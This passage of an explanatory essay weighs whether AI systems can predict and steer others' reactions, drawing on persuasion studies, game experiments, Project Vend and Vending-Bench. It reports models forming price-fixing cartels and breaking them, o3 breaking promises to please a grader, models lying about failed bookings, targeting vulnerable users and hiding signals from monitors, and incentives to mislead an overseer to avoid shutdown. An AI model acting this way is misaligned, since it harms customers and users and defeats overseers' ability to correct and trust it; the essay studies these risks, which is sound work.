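The prediction about persuasion has fared worse. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change after a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

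| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and were paid to prepare. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about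 as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised 7 pence more. This doesn't settle the prediction as worded, because giving to charity costs the donor money but isn't clearly against the donor's interests. But the result counts against the reasoning behind the prediction, because trained people were evidently not near the limit of what a persuader can achieve in writing.

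However, the effect had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. They found no lasting effect on donations from either. A planner could therefore gain a lot from such a conversation before a vote next week, but much less if the support is needed next year.

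Persuasion is also harder when people haven't agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

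Other people can undo persuasion as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that later corrections reversed the increase. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence that such persuasion works outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so Tadepalli's finding is weaker evidence than the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

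### Forecasting an event and predicting a reaction

In forecasting tests, forecasters predict what will happen, and their answers normally don't affect the result. A planner needs to know what others would do if it took a particular action, and how that differs from what they would do otherwise. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which assume that something else happens, and causal ones, which estimate the difference it makes.

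Suppose a baker has cut prices in 100 past weeks. In 80 of them flour was cheap, and a rival also cut prices 90% of the time. In the other 20, flour was at its usual price, and the rival cut prices 30% of the time. A forecaster who knows only that the baker will cut prices should therefore expect a 78% chance that the rival will too. But if the baker is considering a cut this week, with flour at its usual price, the chance is 30%. And if the rival cuts prices in 10% of such weeks even when the baker doesn't, the baker's cut raises the chance by only 20 percentage points. A baker who relied on the 78% estimate might abandon a profitable cut.

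Alexander suggests that AI could make causal forecasts by accounting for many such variables, as the baker did with the price of flour. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI. This works only if the forecaster includes the variables that matter. Even then, a rival's past reactions may not predict how it will react to a policy it has never seen, as Lucas argued about government policies.

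There is little evidence on how well AI does at predicting reactions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one move and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real rival.

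Copying market prices doesn't help here either. There is no market on how a rival would respond to a price cut that only the baker knows about, and opening one would tell the rival about the plan. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but it relied heavily on market prices and might perform quite differently without them.

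A planner also uses forecasts to choose between plans, which makes forecast errors more harmful. Suppose ten plans are equally good, but each forecast of a plan's profit has a random error with a standard deviation of $10,000. The plan with the best forecast will on average look about $15,000 better than it is. This bias doesn't arise in a forecasting tournament, because nobody picks the questions by how favourable the forecasts look.

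The persuasion experiments come closer to measuring reactions, since they record how people respond to what the AI does. But they mostly measure one person's response within minutes, with no opponent in the conversation. The AI also seems to have succeeded by supplying more claims, which isn't strong evidence that it could predict the person it was talking to.

### Gaining without long-range prediction

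A planner with a distant goal can often manage without distant forecasts. The bakery's analyst had almost no advantage a year ahead but a large one a month ahead. If the bakery can change its prices every month, it can use the month-ahead forecast twelve times and never needs the year-ahead one. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore applies most strongly to plans that people can't revise after starting them.

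Putting off decisions that are hard to reverse also helps. Suppose a courier firm can buy vans for $1,000,000. The vans will bring in $2,000,000 if its rival doesn't react and nothing if it does, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. Buying now gives an average profit of zero. If the firm instead hires a few vans for $100,000, sees what the rival does, and buys only if there is no reaction, its average profit is $400,000. A perfect forecast would raise the average profit from zero to $500,000, so the trial achieves four-fifths of that gain without any model of the rival.

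The trial has to last longer than the rival takes to respond, just as batching works only if the batches last longer than the other agents' memory. The rival might also recognise the trial and hold back until the firm has bought the vans. To allow for that, the firm would again have to predict its rival.

A planner can also remove the other side's ability to respond. The fugitive at the three bridges could disable the pursuer's car, then take the safe bridge without guessing where the pursuer would be. A firm might buy its rival or sign up the only supplier. The planner needs enough power to act before the others do, and the move can bring in someone new, such as a competition regulator.

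This possibility weakens any reassurance about AI that Barak and Edelman's argument offers. A system that couldn't predict what its overseers would do over the next two years might still predict that they could do nothing without access to its controls. It might also gain more by preventing them from acting when their decisions were harder to foresee.

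## Do current AI systems anticipate how others will react?

When a language model explains a choice, it often mentions how someone else might react. It may have used that prediction to decide, followed a habit that was rewarded in training, or written a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice. One way to find out is to change what the model believes about the other party and see whether its behaviour changes. Few experiments do this, and most cover far less time than regulators or voters take to react.

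### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and simple programs. In each round, the players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. One program, Grim Trigger, cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match.

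Each round had some chance of being the match's last. The researchers told the models this chance and varied it between tournaments. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated. It also shows the expected points from always cooperating or always defecting against Grim Trigger, calculated without the 30-round limit.

| Chance of ending | Expected rounds | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
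|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Against Grim Trigger, always defecting scores higher than always cooperating only if the chance that the game ends after each round is above 50%. Google's Gemini roughly followed this pattern, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation scored lowest. After each phase of a tournament, the researchers made more copies of the successful players and fewer of the others. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases.

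Gemini didn't need to predict what any particular opponent would do to make this change. A match that will probably end after one round leaves little time for anyone to retaliate, just as a baker judging a price cut over one week can ignore a rival who is slow to respond. Gemini's behaviour therefore shows that it responds to the horizon, which is easier to establish than whether it models the other player.

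The models also had to give a reason for every move. Two other language models labelled about a tenth of the 31,949 reasons. The next table shows how many mentioned the opponent or the horizon, counting only those the two labellers agreed on.

| Chance of ending | Moves that open a match | Gemini mentions opponent | OpenAI's models mention opponent | Gemini mentions horizon | OpenAI's models mention horizon |
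|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 58% |
| 25% | about 25% | 81% | 86% | 55% | 43% |
| 75% | about 75% | 30% | 1 of 11 | 99% | 3 of 10 |

The models seem to pay more attention to the opponent when they expect to play longer. This may be because opening moves, when the opponent hasn't done anything yet, make up a smaller share of longer matches. Gemini's reasons left out the opponent 8%, 19% and 70% of the time in the three tournaments, close to the share of opening moves in each. The models may therefore have discussed the opponent whenever there was a history to discuss, regardless of how long they expected to keep playing. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same move, such as the second, across tournaments.

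The percentages are also rough. Payne and Alloui-Cros put Gemini's overall rate of mentioning the horizon at 94%, which is hard to reconcile with the lower rates in most of its games. One labeller counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's strategy, while the other also counted any reason that depended on the opponent's earlier moves. A player who says "they defected, so I will too" would meet the second standard, but is copying a move and may not be predicting anything.

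Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' stated reasons drove their moves. In a rare case where Gemini cooperated in the 75% tournament, it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, a length at which cooperation would have made sense. They also found that OpenAI's models retaliated against a defection 76% of the time when their stated reasons discussed the opponent and never when they didn't. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is about to retaliate has an obvious reason to mention what the opponent did.

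Even when a system correctly predicts another agent's move, the prediction may not affect its own choice. When Gemini played against a program that alternated between cooperating and defecting, it predicted from the pattern that the program would defect next. It then reasoned that defecting would earn it more whatever the program did.

### Training a model to steer another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could learn to influence what another learns, using two copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2. In the baseline, each copy learned from its own results after every 20 rounds and treated the other as a fixed part of the environment. The researchers then made one copy a "shaper". Its opponent still learned after every 20 rounds, but the shaper updated its behaviour only after 100 rounds, to raise its total over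 all of them.

They tried this in several games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can settle for hunting a hare alone. The table gives the average points per round after training.

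| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma where the shaper gains most if both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, the shaper's opponent lost almost every round, though it could have averaged zero by choosing at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while so that its opponent would keep cooperating, and then slowly cut back further. When the opponent started out less cooperative, the shaper took longer to begin exploiting it. The last two rows show that shaping can also leave both players better off.

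These results are clearer evidence that the shaper influenced its opponent than that it predicted the opponent's reactions. The shaper chose each move without writing any reasoning, and it could have learned a habit that worked on this kind of learner through trial and error. An ordinary learner with a summary of its current set of rounds didn't become a shaper, so extra information about past rounds doesn't explain the influence. But Garcia Segura and colleagues measured only moves and payoffs, so they didn't test whether the shaper could predict how its opponent would respond to something new.

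The results also don't show that the AI systems people use today do this unprompted. The shaper needed 200 to 300 cycles of training to do it, in games with two possible moves. Each trial lasted only 100 rounds, but the opponent updated its strategy several times in that span, so the experiment did include reactions that build up. No opponent reasoned about why it was losing or could leave the game.

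### A shop whose customers try to cheat it

People can change their tactics much more freely than a player with two moves. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Staff soon talked it into handing out discount codes, giving items away and selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost.

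One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. The shopkeeper, an AI nicknamed Claudius, agreed the point was excellent and later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius could describe how its customers were behaving, but it didn't act on that understanding for long.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that a second phase with newer models went better and largely ended the loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A rule like this protects a shop from hard bargaining even if its manager doesn't predict who will bargain or how.

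Anthropic also added an AI manager, which cut the number of discounts by about 80%. But the manager approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so customers could still get money out of the shop.

Customers were adapting to the shop much faster than it was adapting to them. They had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and its manager were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the manager's name, another employee got Claudius to announce that a colleague named Mihir was now the company's CEO.

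The better profits are therefore weak evidence that Claudius had learned to anticipate people. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training to be helpful, which would make them a learned habit. When Anthropic's staff had mostly lost interest in testing the shop, the company invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try. The reporters manipulated Claudius into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claudius's results had been improving for months, but it still wasn't prepared for new people using new tricks.

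Fortune (2026) reported that about 25 journalists also tried to break a later agent, Vendo, as soon as Andon Labs gave them access. Vendo refused to buy them firearms or marijuana, and one editor tried a fake letter on hotel letterhead. Refusing a forbidden item takes less foresight than predicting what a customer will try next.

### Price-fixing among rival models

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI, the model has to deal with delayed deliveries and with suppliers who try to take advantage of it. In the Arena, the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

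Some models fix prices more readily than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models, but also did worse at the business. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena.

In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten with so few runs. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that the number of emails didn't fully explain the difference, because a larger share of Fable 5's emails were about coordinating.

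In a round played in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol faced Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell it for less than $2.15 and promised the others that they would all sell out at a profit within days. Once they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Suppose 300 customers would split equally among the three models' machines if all charged $2.15, but would otherwise all buy from the cheapest. Each model would make $65 under the agreement, while Sol would make $192 by undercutting the others, as long as they didn't respond.

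This looks like a plan that relied on predicting the rivals. Sol gained from the extra cent only if the others believed its offer and kept their prices up. But language models learn from texts that contain many stories about cartels and members who cheat, so Sol may have been repeating a familiar pattern. A more informative test would pair it with rivals known to ignore agreements and see whether it still proposed one.

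According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 earned 37% less than the roughly $11,200 it had averaged over five runs without competitors, though the two settings may differ in other ways. Sol won after breaking the agreement it had proposed, but one round isn't enough to tell whether it won because it undercut its rivals.

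The longest horizon in any of these experiments is a simulated year, and the score is only the bank balance at the end of it. Real companies that fix prices by email may be prosecuted several years later, but a model that ignored this risk would score no lower in the simulation.

### Graders and evaluators

In much of its training, a language model's reward depends on a *grader*, an automated process that scores its answers. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

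In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that each could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

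The models were *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, versions saved partway through training. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew during training from 16 percentage points to 78.

The documents had to describe both parties because, in preliminary tests, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. A model that learned only the grader's preference might therefore have followed it to please users. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. With harmless preferences,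 such as single or double quotation marks in code, o3 again sided more with the grader as training went on.

This is the best evidence here that a model uses information about another party, because its behaviour changed when the researchers changed that information. The evidence also doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. In tests designed to reveal attention to graders, the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so someone who read only their reasoning would have missed some of those actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the risk was reading too much into the reasons given.

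The finding is limited evidence of foresight. The researchers supplied the belief, so the experiment shows that the model acted on it, but not that the model could have worked out the grader's preferences by itself. The checkpoints had no safety training, and released models may behave differently. A grader is also very simple to anticipate. It scores the work after the task, and the model doesn't have to consider how the grader might change its standards over the next two years or ally with someone else.

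Models can also take account of people who test them. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code its users wanted instead of the code the grader was said to prefer. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. If it is common, a model could treat simulated customers or regulators well because it expects an evaluator to be watching, and testers would learn little about how it treats real ones.

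## Can an AI take reactions into account without steering people?

An AI that plans a city's transport can use a forecast of the council's reaction to choose a plan the council will accept, or to work out how to change what the council will accept. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of approval. A month spent improving the routes would raise this to 60%, and a month spent playing on councillors' fears would raise it to 80%. If the AI is rewarded only for approval, it does best by playing on their fears.

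Everitt and colleagues' condition for such an incentive holds here, because the system's choice affects the councillors' opinions, which in turn affect its reward. But the condition shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether a system would act on that incentive depends on what information it has, what it can do and what else its objective includes.

### From predicting people to influencing them

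Carlsmith defines a planner as having *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world. Such a planner could predict, about as accurately as a person, how people would respond if it resisted being switched off. A language model that writes a good essay about resisting shutdown doesn't qualify if it uses none of that knowledge in its plans. The Go program AlphaGo doesn't qualify either, because its models cover only the board.

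Carlsmith expects developers to want systems with strategic awareness, because a system needs much the same understanding to deal with other agents and to see how to reach its goals. Strategic awareness may also be hard to keep out of systems that learn from large amounts of internet text.

A system that can predict its own shutdown has a reason to prevent it only if its goal counts what would happen afterwards, it can affect the decision, and no constraint outweighs the gain. Suppose a transit AI earns a point for each day it keeps the buses on time, over 1,000 days, and its overseer plans to switch it off after day 100. A misleading email that changed the overseer's mind would gain the AI 900 points. The email would gain it nothing if it earned points only for keeping today's buses on time. An AI that could send only timetables couldn't send the email, though it might still use the timetables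 to mislead the overseer.

If a misleading email would gain an AI 900 points and the overseer would catch only 30% of such emails, a 2,000-point penalty is too small to deter the AI. The expected penalty is 600 points, so the AI still scores higher by sending the email. The penalty would have to exceed 3,000 points.

Planning further ahead can give a system a reason to change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for people with two possible sets of preferences.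 If the average rating after a permanent change would be higher than anything the system could achieve without it, then causing the change is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

A short horizon can also create incentives to influence people. Clickbait wins a click today but erodes users' trust in the site later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore can't remove every incentive to influence people, although it does rule out influence that takes longer than the horizon to work.

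### Leaving people out of the model

*Thoughts on Human Models*, the 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant that called for systems without models of people, compares human review to an exam. An exam measures students' knowledge of a subject well unless they have studied past papers instead of the subject. Similarly, review works less well if the AI has learned what convinces reviewers.

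Suppose half of an AI's transit plans are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 82% of the plans that pass are good. If the AI knows what reviewers find convincing and uses this to get 80% of its bad plans past them, only 53% of the plans that pass are good. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem, because developers who keep rejecting systems with visible flaws will eventually select one whose flaws they can't see. But they expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that searches for convincing plans.

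The essay also warned that modelling people is close to manipulating them, and Garrabrant later explained that they are close in the sense that an overseer would find it hard to tell them apart. An overseer might be able to check that a system is thinking about physics and not about people. Once the system has a legitimate reason to think about people, it is much harder to check that it isn't working out how to manipulate them.

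Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties. Instructions usually leave out things that people care about, and a system without a model of people can't fill them in. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Systems that model people may also simply perform better. It isn't obvious how to get from a system that can prove theorems or build things atom by atom to a better future for people. Separately, theorems about world models suggest that a system needs some ability to predict people to be competent at a wide range of tasks involving them.

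Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant in 2021. His main objection was that human oversight itself teaches a system about people. If overseers judge how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers, their feedback contains information about how people think. Avoiding human models would therefore mean giving up a kind of oversight that might make systems much safer. The amount a system learns from this oversight depends on its task. Shah guessed, with figures made up for illustration, that it might increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, but add only 1% for a system used in sales.

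Shah also thought that a science system without human models would be the more frightening option if it were extremely capable. If it sought more resources, it might quickly learn about people, and nobody would have trained it to help them. Shah still favours applying AI to physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. Transit planning seems closer to sales, because passengers, residents and councillors determine whether a plan works.

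### Four designs for a transit planner

Suppose a city wants a tram line and rewards its planning AI for the number of tram trips people take. A line along River Street would carry 50,000 trips a day and one along Hill Road 40,000. But shopkeepers on River Street may sue, and if they do, the city will build only part of that line, which would carry 20,000. To discourage a lawsuit, the city could add loading bays for the shops, which would cut the full line's trips to 48,000, or run a misleading campaign about what the line would do for trade.

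| Plan | Chance of a lawsuit | Average trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| River Street | 80% | 26,000 |
| Hill Road | 0% | 40,000 |
| River Street with loading bays | 10% | 45,200 |
| River Street with the misleading campaign | 5% | 48,500 |

An AI that **ignores reactions** picks the plain River Street line, expecting 50,000 trips, and gets 26,000. It needs to know little about people, which makes it easier to audit, and it has no reason to mislead anyone. However, anyone who understands how it plans can take advantage of it. For example, a speculator could buy the land it will need, and the AI wouldn't anticipate this.

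An AI can instead **treat predicted reactions as fixed conditions**. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general method for this. The designer marks some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating them. People's political beliefs might be an example. Whatever the system does, its reward is then calculated as if those parts had developed the way they would have under some default action.

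In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the designer calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, so it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

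For the tram line, the result depends on what the designer fixes. If the AI must assume an 80% chance of a lawsuit for any line on River Street, it gains nothing from the misleading campaign or the loading bays, so it picks Hill Road. A better version would fix what the shopkeepers believe and want, but let them respond to the design of the line. The AI would then choose the loading bays and still gain nothing from the campaign. But someone has to specify which changes count as influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also note that effects of this kind generally can't be measured by experiment once they extend beyond a single step. The designer has to simulate them or make further assumptions.

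A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them by accident. In a simulation of a recommendation system, the method slowed the change in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But users' tastes changed even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An AI that takes reactions as given can also treat people unfairly. If the residents of Hill Road wouldn't sue because they can't afford a lawyer, it will send the noise and the building work there.

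If the AI **reports its forecasts to a human who decides**, an official can see all four plans, consider whether each is fair to Hill Road, choose the loading bays and reject the campaign. Leaving the decision to an official takes longer, and one who wants the misleading campaign now has a forecast of how well it would work. If the city rewards the AI for having its advice accepted, the AI may also gain by slanting its report, because the official becomes one more person whose reaction affects its reward. Rewarding accurate forecasts would reduce this problem, but the city can check only the forecast for the plan it carries out.

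Finally, an AI that **chooses actions to change reactions** runs the campaign, because that brings in 3,300 more trips a day than the loading bays. The same freedom would let it hold a public meeting or correct a false rumour. A designer who wants to allow those but not the campaign might reward the AI for giving people what they want instead of for trips, but what they want may change. For example, residents who oppose a tram line may come to value it once it runs, so an AI that goes by their present opinions would never propose it. But if the AI goes by their later opinions, any campaign that wins them over will seem justified.

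Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of the most cautious allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In the example of Bob and his conspiracy theories, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people help each other acceptably without having settled the question.

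### Compliance, evasion and manipulation

Suppose the transit AI expects a ban on diesel buses in three years. It could buy electric buses now, register its diesel buses in a neighbouring town that the ban won't cover, or send the regulator misleading emissions data. All three rely on the same forecast and may save the city from a fine. If training rewards only avoiding fines, it can't teach the system to prefer the electric buses.

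*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By this standard, the misleading data are manipulation. Registering the buses elsewhere deceives nobody, so a rule against manipulation wouldn't prevent it.

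One way to catch both is to ask whether the plan would still work if the regulator knew all about it. The electric buses would pass. The false data would fail, and so would the registrations if the regulator could extend the ban to cover them. This test is imperfect because some honest plans also depend on secrecy. For example, a city buying buses has good reason not to tell the seller the most it would pay.

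Training can make manipulation harder to see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one task, a model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In another task, which resembled therapy, only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

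The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The users were simulated, and the vulnerable ones had descriptions that hinted they were gullible, so identifying such people may be harder in real life. But the experiment shows that a system can learn to manipulate and still behave well with almost everyone.

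A monitor that counts an AI's manipulative techniques can catch objectionable conduct, but developers can't rely on the count to measure how much that conduct affects people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning people over to one side of a policy question, and in some conversations also told it to use manipulative techniques. How often Gemini used these techniques didn't consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

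Another approach, used in MONA, is to reward the system for how good its actions look beforehand instead of for how they turn out. Its developers, Farquhar and colleagues, tested it on loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

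The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval of the rewriting on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. For the diesel ban, this suggests rewarding the transit AI when reviewers judge its approach to the regulator sound, whether or not the city later pays a fine. The reviewers would then have to recognise evasion themselves.

A trained model might help with oversight. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small game where the player can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. With a trained overseer, the best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with an ideal overseer. Heath trained the system for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to do the task reliably or to cheat. The absence of cheating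 is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Dividing a long project into short tasks

A city could also keep the AI away from the people whose reactions matter. It could divide a ten-year tram project into short tasks, such as forecasting traffic on one street or checking a drawing for errors, and have human staff deal with the council, residents and contractors. Barak and Edelman had this kind of short-term system in mind.

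In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report, Carlsmith argued that much useful work, including a lot of AI safety research, doesn't require AIs to have long-term goals. They could write papers, run short experiments and look for bugs, and earn their reward within a short time. Carlsmith argued that such AIs could even help people reach a long-term goal that they couldn't reach alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could still enable them to do it, if the person can recognise good suggestions. A poor judge will get plans that look good but don't work. Carlsmith considers that less dangerous than plans designed to give an AI control.

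Carlsmith accepts several objections. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may not be able to ensure a system pursues only short-term reward. People could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term planner. Companies might also get better results if they train systems on long-term goals, and Carlsmith expects many to do so.

Someone also has to plan across the pieces. One AI may suggest closing a street for six months to save money, and another may schedule work on the next street during the same months. Each suggestion may be sensible on its own, but together they could cut off the shops and cause the lawsuit that the loading bays were supposed to prevent. If a human coordinator has to foresee this, the project still depends on how well a person can predict reactions over ten years. The coordinator could ask an AI for forecasts, but that brings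 back the risk of slanted reports.

If software coordinates several AI systems, the combined system may plan for the long term even if none of its parts does. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans, a second predicts the company's long-term earnings from each plan, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. None of these systems pursues higher long-term earnings, but the combination does. People could perform some of these roles as a check, but this helps only if their decisions can change what the whole system does.

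Such checks also take a lot of time. If a project has 50 tasks, and each takes an AI one day and a human reviewer a week, the project takes 400 days. Doubling the AI's speed would save 25 days, while reviewing only one task in five would save 280. Dividing the project into larger tasks would also reduce the number of reviews, but Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, which might mean very short steps for very capable systems.

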